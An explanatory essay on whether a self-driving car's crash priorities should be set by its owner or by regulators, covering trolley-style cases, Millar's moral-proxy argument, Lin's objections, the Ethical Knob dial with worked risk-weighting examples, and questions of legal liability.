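# Who should set a self-driving car's crash priorities: the owner or the regulator

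## Who decides what a self-driving car does in an unavoidable crash

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Such cars may well crash less often than cars that people drive, but they will still crash, and in some crashes the software will have more than one possible manoeuvre. It might brake in a straight line and hit the person ahead, or swerve and injure the passenger. Since about 2013, philosophers, lawyers and economists have argued over who should set the priorities that determine who bears more of the danger. Some would leave them to the car's owner or passengers, while others want the state to write one rule for every car. A compromise would have the state require a default rule that owners could change within limits. Others think that cars should not rank human lives at all.

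### Why someone has to settle it before the crash

Engineers can make unavoidable crashes less likely but cannot rule them out. Roboticists call a situation in which every possible movement ends in a crash an "inevitable collision state". Some people in the industry doubt that self-driving cars will ever face this problem. David Twohig, who has worked for the self-driving company Waymo, calls it a myth in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), because a self-driving car should in theory never get into a position where it cannot prevent the accident. But Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, notes that a passenger car travelling at 100 km/h needs three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer needs eight. To be completely safe, a car would have to predict correctly what everyone nearby will do over those seconds,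 and it cannot do this in close traffic. Taking human drivers off the road would not be enough either, since cars also hit animals, pedestrians and cyclists. Goodall counts about 256,000 US crashes with wildlife in 2000, along with 73,000 involving pedestrians and 51,000 involving cyclists. A good automated car would presumably avoid many of these, but not all.

Handing control back to a person does little to solve the problem. American highway designers allow drivers 7 to 14 seconds to notice and react to something unusual, or 200 to 400 metres at 100 km/h. In one test-track study that Goodall cites, a quarter of the subjects were reading while the car drove itself.

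Most of us would forgive a driver who panics and swerves the wrong way. When software handles the crash, its programmers cannot plead panic, because they had time to get it right, as the philosopher Patrick Lin pointed out in *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, a 2013 article for The Atlantic. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) adds that talk of the car's "split-second decisions" is somewhat misleading, because people make the decision that matters morally at the planning stage, months or years earlier, and the car carries it out.

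Planners can't avoid ethical choices by leaving ethics out of the code, because the car will still do something in an unavoidable crash. If its only instruction is to brake as hard as possible and stay in its lane, people in the lane bear the risk and people on the pavement do not, however many are in each place. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* defends roughly this policy, arguing that, given how vehicles actually behave, the car's best emergency stop gives the best result in every such case. That may be right more often than philosophers acknowledge, but it is still a policy about who gets hurt, and someone has to adopt it. Ordinary driving involves similar choices. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* that following more closely lets more traffic through but raises the risk of rear-end collisions. Few passengers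 will ever know that an engineer made that trade-off for them.

### Three standard cases

Much of the argument relies on three imagined crashes that the researchers Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan used in 2016. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) reuse them in *The Ethical Knob*. In each, the car can stay on course or swerve, and somebody dies either way.

- Several pedestrians or one passer-by: staying on course kills several pedestrians, and swerving kills one passer-by. The passenger is safe throughout, so self-interest does not come into it.
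- One pedestrian or the passenger: staying on course kills one pedestrian, and swerving kills the passenger. It is one life against one, and counting gives no answer.
- Several pedestrians or the passenger: staying on course kills several pedestrians, and swerving kills the passenger. Here the numbers point one way and the passenger's interest points the other.

The last case is where an owner's choice and a regulator's seem most likely to come apart, and it gets most of the attention.

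A self-driving car has to respond to an unavoidable crash without knowing who will die. Nyholm and Smids imagine a heavy truck veering into the path of a self-driving car with five people aboard. The car can take the collision or swerve onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. The software has only estimates of the truck's speed and weight, and the truck driver may still steer back or brake in the last half-second. The grip of the road is also uncertain, as are the passengers' health and whether they are wearing seat belts, and the man might jump clear. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people would refuse to hit the man if he were certain to die, but would accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him to save the five. That leaves open whether a 10 per cent chance would be acceptable.

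Suppose the head-on collision would kill each of the five passengers with probability 0.3, and swerving would kill the pedestrian with probability 0.1. The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 if the car holds its course and 0.1 if it swerves. The car would swerve under a rule that minimises expected deaths, but not under a rule against ever steering at a bystander. If a rule permits steering at a bystander only when the danger to him is small, someone must decide what probability counts as small. The car therefore needs both a ranking of outcomes from best to worst and a measure of how much risk to one person is acceptable to reduce the risk to another.

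Philosophers disagree about whether cases like these have anything to do with real driving. The cases derive from the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Nyholm and Smids doubt that this helps much with cars. The bystander acts alone and at once on a handful of facts, whereas many parties plan a car's behaviour in advance and can take any consideration into account. The thought experiment also sets aside legal and moral responsibility, which nobody can do after a real crash, and it assumes certainty where a car has only probabilities. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that idealised cases can still be informative, just as the ideal gas law is useful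 for understanding real gases even though no gas is ideal. His stronger reply, on risk, is that someone has to say how good or bad each outcome is before anyone can compute an expected value, and trolley cases help with that. He concedes, though, that engineers should not feed such cases directly into collision algorithms, partly because the car will not know for sure how many people are involved and partly because driving software tends to learn its behaviour instead of following explicit rules. This leaves the two sides not very far apart. Nyholm himself, in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), came to think that the comparison is useful at least indirectly, because working out where it fails makes clear what matters on the road. It seems fair to use the three cases to find out where proposed rules disagree, but unwise to treat them as a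 specification.

Trolley problems are also a poor guide to how people have died. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, but the car did not face a choice between victims. Chen and colleagues recount that its sensors detected her about six seconds before the impact, and the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown. They judge forced choices between victims to be rare compared with failures of this kind. Engineers still use the trolley problem, however. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a paper on training cars from human feedback, describes every junction where a collision is imminent as a trolley problem in some form.

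### The positions, and two meanings of "default"

An ethics setting is the part of a car's software that determines who bears how much of the risk when the car cannot avoid a collision. The user chooses a personal ethics setting (PES), while the law requires the same mandatory ethics setting (MES) in every car. The no-setting view is that cars should contain no rule for choosing one human life over another. Its defenders must still explain what the car does when it is about to hit someone, and the obvious answer is an emergency stop. Third parties are the people outside the car, including pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles.

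"User" can mean a car's owner or its passenger. The philosopher Jason Millar would give the choice to the owner. Contissa and colleagues would give it to the passenger, who could change the setting from one trip to the next, for instance when there is a child on board. The owner and the passenger may be the same person in a family car, but not in a taxi. It is not obvious that a fleet company should decide how much its customers' lives count, or that a customer on a ten-minute ride should decide how much the lives of people on the pavement count.

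Crash settings could also be partly mandatory and partly personal. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, raises the possibility of general limits that apply to everyone's car, within which some people might be more altruistic than the rules expect.

Proposals of this sort tend to rely on the word "default", which has two meanings here. A preselected default is a setting that applies unless the owner changes it, such as giving passengers and third parties equal weight. A fallback rule applies when the owner has chosen a setting but it does not determine what the car should do. Contissa and colleagues need fallback rules in at least two cases. If the owner has chosen equal weight and the car must hit either one pedestrian or a wall, killing its one passenger, the setting produces a tie. They suggest breaking it with a standing presumption in favour of one side or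 with a random choice. If only people outside the car are in danger, as with the several pedestrians and the passer-by, a setting that weighs passengers against third parties gives no answer, so they would have the car minimise deaths. Lin had seen the general need in 2013, when he wrote that programmers must lay down "guiding principles for unforeseen scenarios". Different people can write the two kinds of default for the same car, so a regulator could leave the choice of setting entirely to owners and still dictate every fallback rule.

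### Who decides, and what they ought to decide

Who should choose a car's crash priorities is a separate question from which priorities are right. Someone can believe that cars ought to minimise deaths and still think that each owner should be free to choose otherwise, just as a person can disapprove of smoking but oppose a ban. A mandate would not have to minimise deaths either, since a state could order every car to protect its passengers first.

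Nyholm and Smids point out that a society has to agree to let owners choose, so some collective decision is needed either way. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich goes further and argues that, because people disagree about morality, crash rules should be a social compromise rather than a moral answer. Keeling agrees that broad acceptance is necessary but says it is not sufficient, because a society might agree on an immoral rule, and that would be a reason to reject it. This seems right, and it applies to owners as much as to parliaments, since either could have the authority to choose and still choose badly.

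Hardly anyone in the debate argues that the manufacturer should decide, but if neither users nor the state set a car's priorities, its maker will, deliberately or not. Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to push makers towards protecting passengers, because passengers choose the car. In 2016, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes told an interviewer at the Paris motor show that the company's self-driving cars would always put their owners first. According to Nyholm, he retracted the statement after an outcry.

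### From 2013 to now

The academic debate is recent. In 2013 Anders Sandberg and Heather Bradshaw-Martin discussed letting people choose their cars' ethics, and Lin's Atlantic article presented the trolley comparison to general readers. In 2014 Millar argued that a car should act as a proxy for its owner's moral outlook, and Lin's *Here's a terrible idea* attacked adjustable settings. Goodall's work from the same period explained why crashes would raise ethical questions. In 2016 Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published survey evidence that people like the idea of cars that minimise deaths but would prefer to ride in one that protects them. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for a mandatory setting at about the same time, and in 2017 Contissa and colleagues responded by proposing a dial that would let the passenger choose the setting.

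Nearly a decade later, no car on sale appears to offer its user a crash-ethics setting. The closest thing is a choice of driving style. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), Tesla has withdrawn the control that let owners set a top speed for its Full Self-Driving system and now gives them five "Speed Profiles", running from Sloth to Mad Max. These govern how fast the car goes and how often it overtakes and changes lanes, but not whom it hits in an unavoidable crash. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes the system as Level 2 driver assistance, so it is not fully self-driving and the person behind the wheel is responsible at all times.

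Still, a faster car is more dangerous to the people around it, so an owner who picks Tesla's Mad Max mode is already making a choice about other people's risk. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* reports that Sweden has warned the European Union not to approve FSD across the bloc unless Tesla stops letting cars exceed posted speed limits.

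## The case for letting the owner choose

Jason Millar makes the best-known argument for leaving crash priorities to the person in the car. He presented it to general readers in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) and to engineers in *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), and he builds it around a case he calls the tunnel problem. You are alone in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, about to enter a tunnel, when a child tries to run across, trips and falls in the middle of the lane. The car cannot stop in time, so it can either carry on and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

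### Millar's argument

In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (2016), Millar begins by rejecting technological neutrality, the view that only people can be right or wrong and that their tools are just tools. He describes Jane, an imagined patient with a defibrillator in her chest that shocks her heart whenever the rhythm becomes dangerous. Jane is dying of pancreatic cancer and wants the device turned off so that it will not give her a painful shock in her last moments. Her physician refuses on the ground that turning it off would be a kind of assisted suicide. If Jane's heart fails, the defibrillator will carry out the physician's decision about how she should die.

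Millar calls a device in this position a moral proxy, a term from medical ethics for someone who makes decisions on a patient's behalf. The car in the tunnel case is a proxy for whoever chose its setting. If engineers at Google programmed it to protect the passenger whenever the car is not legally at fault, it is Google's proxy.

Engineers make thousands of decisions for the people who use their products, and hardly anyone minds. Millar objects to their deciding the tunnel problem because he thinks it differs from an ordinary design problem in two ways. It has no right answer, so an engineer who picks one answer for every customer can only pick arbitrarily, as he puts it in a shorter version for Quartz. The passenger may also die, which makes it an end-of-life decision from the passenger's side.

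Well into the twentieth century, doctors commonly made life-and-death decisions for their patients. Today a patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether the staff should attempt resuscitation if the heart stops. Medical ethicists call it paternalism when a doctor imposes such a decision without consent, and they reject it except in very special circumstances. Millar concludes that designers who settle the tunnel problem for their customers are paternalistic in the same way, even when they happen to pick what the passenger would have picked, because the passenger still had no say.

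Millar expects people's choices to vary. A very old driver might always give up her life to save a child, and a devoted animal lover might hit a wall to avoid a deer, though most people might not want the car to swerve at all. The manufacturer would have to explain what the settings mean and then ask the owner to choose. In a WIRED article that Hot Air's *You should have a say in your robot car's code of ethics* (2014) excerpts, Millar even suggested treating a failure to get informed consent on such matters as a kind of product defect. He is also wary of preselected defaults, because an owner may never find out what they do.

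Millar wants carmakers to ask users only where the stakes for them are high. He draws a comparison with intensive care, where a patient agrees to a course of treatment and a nurse can then choose among many drugs without asking again, as long as the choice falls within the accepted standard of care. If carmakers had to ask about every possible crash, he thinks, the burden on design would hold back cars that could save lives.

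Millar would not allow owners every choice. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog post *The Tunnel Problem*, the philosopher Roger Crisp reports that Millar thinks it would be absurd to let someone use a program that swerves only to avoid males. Crisp finds this awkward, because if the tunnel problem has no right answer, it is unclear why people's convictions should count only within a certain range. He thinks it simpler to say that there is a right answer somewhere in a range that excludes sexist rules, but nobody knows where. Owners might still choose within that range, but only because nobody else knows better. Millar could reasonably reply that a question can have many wrong answers without having a single right one. Either way, someone other than the owner has to decide which settings to offer.

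### The reader poll

Millar supports his view of designers with a poll that the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, ran with his help on the website Robohub in June 2014. Respondents read a description of the tunnel problem, then said how the car should react if they were the passenger and who should determine its response. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reports that 64 per cent wanted the car to go straight on and kill the child, and 36 per cent wanted it to swerve. Forty-four per cent wanted the passenger to determine the response, 33 per cent chose lawmakers and only 12 per cent chose the manufacturer or designers.

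Asked how hard the tunnel problem was, 48 per cent of the poll's respondents called it easy, including 51 per cent of those who would swerve and 47 per cent of those who would not. This is perhaps the most useful result for Millar, because it suggests that many people on both sides already have firm views and would not need a regulator to supply them, though firm views can be mistaken.

The poll is weak evidence of public opinion. Only 113 people answered, 93 of them men, and they were readers of a robotics site who chose to take part. The poll also supports owners less than it might seem to, because more than half of the respondents did not choose the passenger. In his 2016 paper, Millar writes that 77 per cent of participants denied that engineers had the moral authority to decide. That figure appears to combine the 44 per cent who chose the passenger with the 33 per cent who chose lawmakers,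 and those two groups disagree about who should decide. The poll is therefore evidence against leaving the decision to carmakers, but it does little to help anyone choose between owners and the state. Millar warns designers not to read too much into such polls, since even a large majority can favour a bad design.

### Where the medical analogy fails

A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, while a passenger who tells his car never to swerve risks somebody else's. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who want a mandatory setting, doubted that the medical analogy applies to cars. Paul, a commenter on Crisp's post, offered a different medical comparison, in which two patients need the same organ to survive and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Most patients would keep it for themselves, and nobody would call that informed consent. Paul concludes that when two lives are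 at stake neither party should decide alone, and that this implies government regulation. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair also treat the decision as collective in their book on crash dilemmas. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, quotes them as writing that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill".

Replying in the comments on the Oxford blog, Millar denied that he simply wanted owners to override safety settings for their own benefit, and he referred readers to his longer paper. But the reason he gives there for letting the passenger decide is that the passenger's life is directly at risk and the manufacturer's is not. That is a good reason to let the passenger decide instead of Google, but it doesn't justify preferring the passenger to the child, whose life is also at risk.

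His 2016 paper makes the difficulty harder to avoid. He introduces the idea of "moral users", everyone whose moral situation a technology changes, and suggests counting Jane's partner and the medical staff around her as well as Jane. A child lying in front of a self-driving car is surely a moral user too.

The analogy with a patient refusing treatment holds for a passenger who travels alone and asks for a car that will hit a wall rather than a child, because she is accepting a risk to herself. Forbidding that choice would be paternalistic in Millar's sense. Consent therefore gives owners a claim to be more altruistic than the rules require, but not more selfish. That claim is weaker when other people are in the car.

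Crisp goes further and suggests that cars should spare innocent pedestrians whatever the passenger wants. He starts with the driver of an ordinary car who must either kill a child in the road or turn into a wall and die. Some people think carrying on would be unjust killing, while others think she may save herself, since she is not to blame for the child's being there. But few would say she does anything wrong if she turns into the wall, so a driver who wants to minimise her chance of acting wrongly should do that. Crisp thinks the same reasoning applies to the users and designers of self-driving cars, so, other things being equal, the cars should kill their users rather than innocent people in the road.

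The argument from the driver to the designer seems doubtful. We approve of the driver because she gives up her own life, whereas a designer who programs the car gives up somebody else's. Two readers of the blog made similar objections, and one pointed out that the passenger might also be a child. Crisp makes an exception for people who step in front of a car on purpose to make it swerve. If the software could not tell them from innocent pedestrians, he says, perhaps every car should carry on without swerving, which would reverse the rule.

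Another commenter argued that passengers should bear the harm when something goes wrong, because they chose fast transport knowing that it endangers other people. This may be a better reason for sparing pedestrians. It doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to sacrifice themselves, though it applies less well to a child in the back seat than to the adult who ordered the car.

### Keeping responsibility with the user

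An older case for personal settings does not depend on consent. Anders Sandberg and Heather Bradshaw-Martin made it in a short abstract in Romportl, Ircing and colleagues' conference volume *Beyond AI* (2013). They observe that a usable self-driving car will sometimes do things that would count as moral decisions if a human driver did them. The car is not a moral agent, so it cannot bear the responsibility. They call it a moral proxy, as Millar later did, and see advantages in keeping responsibility as close to the user as possible. Makers would offer vehicles with different ethical profiles, within limits, and users would keep part of the responsibility that drivers have now by choosing the profile that best matched their settled convictions. Sandberg and Bradshaw-Martin think this might suit moral questions on which people disagree.

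This argument works better for the case of the child in the road, because it applies even when people other than the passenger are at risk. Drivers already make choices that endanger others, and we hold them responsible for those choices. But the argument rests on the assumption that the car should act for its user. Johanna Thoma objects in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) that a self-driving car could equally act for the designers or regulators who control thousands of cars at once.

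A driver chooses for one emergency and a regulator for many, which matters when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose that in one kind of emergency, swerving always breaks someone's leg, while braking in a straight line kills someone once in ten thousand times and otherwise hurts nobody. A driver might reasonably swerve, to be sure of not killing anyone. A regulator who expects a million such emergencies is choosing between a million broken legs and about a hundred deaths. She might still prefer the broken legs, but dislike of risk would give her little reason to, because the number of deaths over a million cases is fairly predictable. The driver's caution therefore seems a good basis for the car's behaviour if the car is the driver's proxy, but not if it is the regulator's.

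Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, defend personal settings as a way to build resilience. They call a system resilient if it keeps what matters most about it when something goes wrong. Their example is the bushfires then burning in Australia. Making a region resilient to fire requires deciding what to protect, which might be human life, wildlife or power plants. They think the same is true of crashes. An ethics setting turns the decision into a high-level command such as "protect the passengers", which the driving software has to take into account before it acts. Without one, they say, machine-learning software would make the decision in ways that might look random to us.

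Soltanzadeh and colleagues think that a personal ethics setting does more than a mandatory one because it respects the user's autonomy, which is worth preserving when something goes wrong. That autonomy is preserved whatever the user picks and however the crash turns out. But the setting preserves autonomy only for the user. The cyclist whom the car hits also had a life to direct, and had no say in the setting.

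They do allow regulators to forbid settings that discriminate by race or gender, and compare this to making people wear seat belts. They argue that the duty to protect others from harm outweighs the duty to respect users' autonomy. It is not clear why this argument should apply only to racist and sexist settings. A setting that always sacrifices pedestrians to save passengers also harms other people, and might well harm more of them.

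Soltanzadeh and colleagues make a more convincing argument about responsibility. They define a responsibility gap as a case where people could have controlled a morally serious event but nobody can fairly take responsibility for it. They imagine a region where thunderstorms are so rare, and lightning rods so expensive, that the law does not require them. Lightning then kills several people in a building without a rod. A rod would have prevented the deaths, but the builder broke no rule, the lawmakers relied on good evidence and the rod makers did nothing wrong. Self-driving cars could create the same gap if society let companies sell them without considering the moral side of their design. The programmers would have had no duty to plan for a crash, and the passengers would have had no control over it. Ethics settings would narrow the gap because makers would have a duty to build them in and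 users would answer for what they chose.

This seems right, but a mandatory setting would also narrow the gap, because people would know whom to blame for a rule the state wrote. The argument therefore supports having some ethics setting rather than none. To prefer a personal setting, one must also believe that responsibility belongs with users rather than officials. Sandberg and Bradshaw-Martin were inclined to accept this, but Patrick Lin was not.

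### Lin's objections

Carmakers had a reason to favor letting owners set a car's ethics. *Self-driving cars need 'adjustable ethics' set by owners*, published in The Conversation in August 2014, presents it as a way to shift liability for a death from the company to the owner. Lin, writing in WIRED the same month, doubted that it would let the company avoid liability and thought that users should be alarmed if it did.

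A user who picked a passenger-first setting last month can't claim he panicked, and neither can the car's programmers. He knew that if the car had to hit someone, it would put its passengers' safety ahead of other people's. Lin argues that any resulting injury is in an important sense premeditated, and compares this to the difference between manslaughter and murder. Users would also have to work out which moral code they could live with and everything that follows from it, which is a lot to ask of someone buying a car.

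The comparison with murder goes too far. Lin writes, "We mean for that to happen", but someone who asks for protection does not normally want anybody else to die, even if he foresees that someone might, and would be glad if the child jumped clear. Still, the user has accepted the possibility of the child's death in advance, in exchange for his own safety. Anyone who wants responsibility to stay with users ought to accept that some of them will deserve blame.

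The user's guilt would not clear the maker, either. Lin imagines a menu that lets owners save men over women, rich people over poor people, or Christians over Muslims. A victim could blame the company both for writing an algorithm that made her a target and for letting a customer run it when someone like her would predictably be harmed. Regulators could ban such settings, but Lin says that many of us also find it offensive to assume that your own life matters more than the lives of five or twenty strangers. If so, the ban would not solve the maker's problem, because many customers would want a passenger-first setting. In the Robohub poll, which Lin cites, 64 per cent of respondents would have let the child die to save themselves.

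Lin would like the industry to try developing ethical standards first, with regulators intervening if it fails. He also mentions limiting makers' liability by law, as governments have done for vaccine makers. Common standards would leave owners much less choice, at least over what the car does in a crash.

### Choosing how the car drives every day

Much of the trouble so far comes from asking owners to choose who dies. They may have a better claim to choose how the car drives from day to day. Johannes Himmelreich has long wanted philosophers to pay more attention to everyday driving. In 2018 he argued that it raises ethical problems of its own, partly because cars face mundane traffic situations so often and partly because designers have to balance safety against mobility. In *No Wheel but a Dial* (2022) he rejects the existing arguments for both personal and mandatory settings, but uses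 them to work out what a good scheme would have to achieve. To meet those requirements, he proposes a form of passenger setting that would give passengers a say in everyday driving. Their choice would then matter on every trip, not just in a crash that will probably never happen.

There seems to be some demand for letting owners choose. An Intel team that tested self-driving car designs reports in WardsAuto that one of the most common responses from potential users was that they wanted a car that drives as they do, following or breaking traffic laws just as they would.

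Some everyday choices are fairly harmless to others. Soltanzadeh and colleagues mention taking the scenic route, cutting emissions, and slowing down to let another vehicle join a busy road. Millar's complaint about paternalism is much more persuasive here, because a passenger who prefers a scenic route is not sacrificing anyone to her tastes. Choosing a speed, however, can put others at risk. Paul, the commenter on the Oxford blog, imagines that manufacturers could eliminate almost all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by having cars drive at 80 per cent of the speed limit, which would make journeys take 25 per cent longer. If owners were free to override this restriction, Paul expects that most would, and they would still be within the legal limit. Pedestrians would then bear a risk so that owners could save time, much as in the tunnel case, except that the risk on each trip would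 be tiny and there would be millions of trips.

Tesla already sells a choice of this kind in cars that a person must supervise, with profiles ranging from Sloth to Mad Max. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has objected to parts of it. In 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to disable a function in its "Assertive" profile that let them roll slowly through some stop signs. In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla about Mad Max after drivers reported that cars in this mode were exceeding speed limits. The agency added that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. That answer will not work for a car that needs no supervision, where the passenger's only contribution to a crash might be the profile she picked. Regulators would have to decide how much extra risk to other people any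 profile may carry.

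## How an owner's setting would steer the car, and who would be liable

Perhaps the most detailed design for a personal setting is the Ethical Knob, which Contissa and two fellow legal scholars at the University of Bologna described in 2017. The passenger uses a dial to set in advance how much weight the car gives to the lives of the people inside it compared with the lives of third parties. The car estimates the risks and applies the passenger's choice, and the manufacturer has to make sure that it does.

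A more radical early version of the proposal, *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, held that cars should have no pre-programmed approach to these dilemmas and that only the passenger should decide. By 2017 the three scholars were exploring what would happen if passengers chose, and their design left several decisions to programmers.

### Three positions on the dial

The simplest knob has three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. In egoistic mode, it does the reverse. In impartial mode, it gives everyone equal weight, so it does whatever kills the fewest people.

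If the car must kill either one pedestrian or its passenger, the altruistic car swerves and kills the passenger, while the egoistic car carries on and kills the pedestrian. The impartial car faces one death either way, so it needs a tie-break. If several pedestrians are in the road, the egoistic car still carries on, but the altruistic and impartial cars swerve.

In the case of the several pedestrians and the passer-by, the car minimises deaths whatever the knob's setting. An owner who thinks it wrong to steer at a bystander, even to save several people, cannot use the knob to prevent it.

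Altruistic and impartial modes also differ when the passengers outnumber the people outside. An impartial car with four people aboard would hit one pedestrian to save the four, but an altruistic car would kill the four to save the pedestrian. Contissa and colleagues prefer a knob to a choice of cars with fixed settings, partly because the user can change the knob between trips. They add that egoistic mode could also protect the user's family.

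### Turning the dial by degrees

Three positions are enough when it is certain who will die, but the car will usually have only probabilities. Contissa and colleagues therefore describe a second version of the knob, which turns continuously from 0 to 1. Its position, x, is the weight on a passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight on a third party's. The car calculates each manoeuvre's "expected disutility" by multiplying the weight on the person at risk by that person's probability of dying, then picks the manoeuvre with the lower figure.

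Suppose the user sets x to 0.6, which makes her own life count 1.5 times as much as a stranger's. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian.

- Swerving: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Going straight: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves. If the pedestrian's probability of dying were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the figure for going straight would fall to 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the car would go straight. An impartial car, with x at 0.5, would still swerve, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is less than 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

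Suppose the user's setting gives weight x to the passenger's risk and 1 − x to the pedestrian's. If p is the passenger's risk from swerving and q is the pedestrian's risk from going straight, the car goes straight when xp is greater than (1 − x)q. With x at 0.6 and p at 0.5, the car goes straight until q reaches 0.75. An impartial car, with x at 0.5, would swerve once q passed 0.5, so the user's preference for herself changes the outcome only when q is between 0.5 and 0.75.

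When more people are at risk, the car multiplies each group's score by the number of people in it. With four passengers and two third parties, and the same risks as in the first example, swerving scores 4 × 0.30 = 1.20 and going straight scores 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, so the car now goes straight. An impartial car would also go straight, but only narrowly, because swerving would kill two people on average and going straight would kill 1.8.

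The continuous knob also allows settings that are much less selfish than the original egoistic mode, which protects the passenger however many people die. If death were certain either way, the car would sacrifice a lone passenger with x at 0.6 to save two pedestrians, since 0.6 is less than 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. To ensure that the car saved her rather than five pedestrians, she would have to set x above five-sixths, or about 0.83. To ensure that it saved her rather than any number of pedestrians, she would have to set x to 1, which gives people outside the car no weight at all, so the car would accept a stranger's certain death to spare her the slightest risk.

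Someone must still decide how the car should weigh risks to different people. Contissa and colleagues imagine a car that will kill one pedestrian with probability 0.9 if it goes straight, or each of three passers-by with probability 0.6 if it swerves. Going straight means 0.9 expected deaths and swerving means 1.8, so a car that minimises expected deaths goes straight. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed an algorithm, inspired by John Rawls's theory of justice, that compares how the worst-off person would fare under each option. A car using it would swerve, because nobody would then face a risk of death above 0.6.

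Contissa and colleagues find it counterintuitive that Leben's approach would make the car swerve. If you didn't know which of the four people you would be, you would want the car to go straight, because your chance of dying would be 0.225 rather than 0.45. They think his approach might be more acceptable for injuries, where three people each losing the use of one leg may be fairer than one person losing the use of both, though they call even this "very debatable". The passenger is not at risk in any of these examples, so the knob can't settle what the car should do, and whoever writes the software has to choose.

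### How selfish a setting should the law allow?

Suppose a user sets x to 0.95. Going straight is certain to kill a pedestrian, and swerving has a 10 per cent chance of killing the user. The car compares 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 with 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and goes straight. With x at 0.99, it would go straight even if swerving carried only a 2 per cent risk, because 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 is still more than 0.01. Over a hundred such crashes, a hundred pedestrians would die to save about two users.

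The table gives the risk to a lone passenger above which the car would accept one third party's certain death.

| Weight on the passenger's life (x) | Passenger's life compared with a third party's | Passenger's risk above which the car accepts a certain death outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | equal | none (a tie at 100%) |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 0.75 | 3 times | 33% |
| 0.95 | 19 times | 5.3% |
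| 0.99 | 99 times | 1.0% |

Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept the more extreme settings. They say that each legal system should decide how much selfishness to allow, through regulation or case law, but do not suggest a figure. If a knob let users pick an illegal setting, Contissa and colleagues would hold the manufacturer liable along with the user, as Lin had argued. Manufacturers would then have good reason to find out what the legal limit was.

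Regulation seems better suited than case law to limiting the setting. A court would normally consider a setting only after a fatal crash, but users and manufacturers need to know the limit before then. If users can consent only to risks to themselves, the regulator should cap the dial at 0.5.

Very altruistic settings may also need a limit when the user has passengers. With x at 0.01, the car would accept the certain death of a child in the back seat to spare a pedestrian a 2 per cent risk of death.

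### The driver, the programmer and the user

Contissa and colleagues start their legal analysis with a human driver who did nothing to create the danger. They think the law could excuse or justify her staying on course in all three standard cases. If she must choose between several pedestrians and one passer-by, she can say that she let people die rather than deliberately killing someone. If her own life is at risk, she can plead a state of necessity, a defence for people who harm others to escape a grave danger.

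The necessity defence varies by country, but it commonly requires that the person faced a present danger of serious bodily harm that she did not voluntarily cause and could not otherwise avoid, and that her action was proportionate to the danger. Contissa and colleagues think the defence would cover a driver who saved herself even if that killed several people. Their slides on the knob illustrate it with two climbers hanging from a fraying rope that cannot hold them both. The upper climber cuts the lower one loose. This is an easier case than the car crash because the lower climber, unlike the pedestrian, was about to die anyway.

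A programmer is in a worse legal position than the driver because her own life is not in danger. Some legal systems may let people plead necessity when they act to save somebody else, but this is controversial. Where the law does not allow that defence, Contissa and colleagues think it very doubtful that she could lawfully choose between one pedestrian and one passenger, because either choice would be arbitrary. They also think no legal system would let her program a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger. She could therefore be guilty of a crime for programming a car to do what a driver might be allowed to do.

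The knob is supposed to solve this by giving the choice back to someone whose life is at stake. The passenger knew when she set it that she might be in danger, so Contissa and colleagues think that necessity may excuse her for putting herself first, as it would a driver. The manufacturer would in principle have no more liability than it does for an ordinary car, except for settings that produce illegal behaviour. Contissa and colleagues expect this to make it easier to bring self-driving cars to market.

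A user who chooses a setting in advance loses one of the driver's defences. A driver who carries on towards several pedestrians may have failed to act in time, but a user who programmed the car to carry on chose that outcome beforehand. Contissa and colleagues conclude that the difference between acting and omitting to act no longer matters for programmers or users, so they want every car to minimise deaths when no passenger is at risk.

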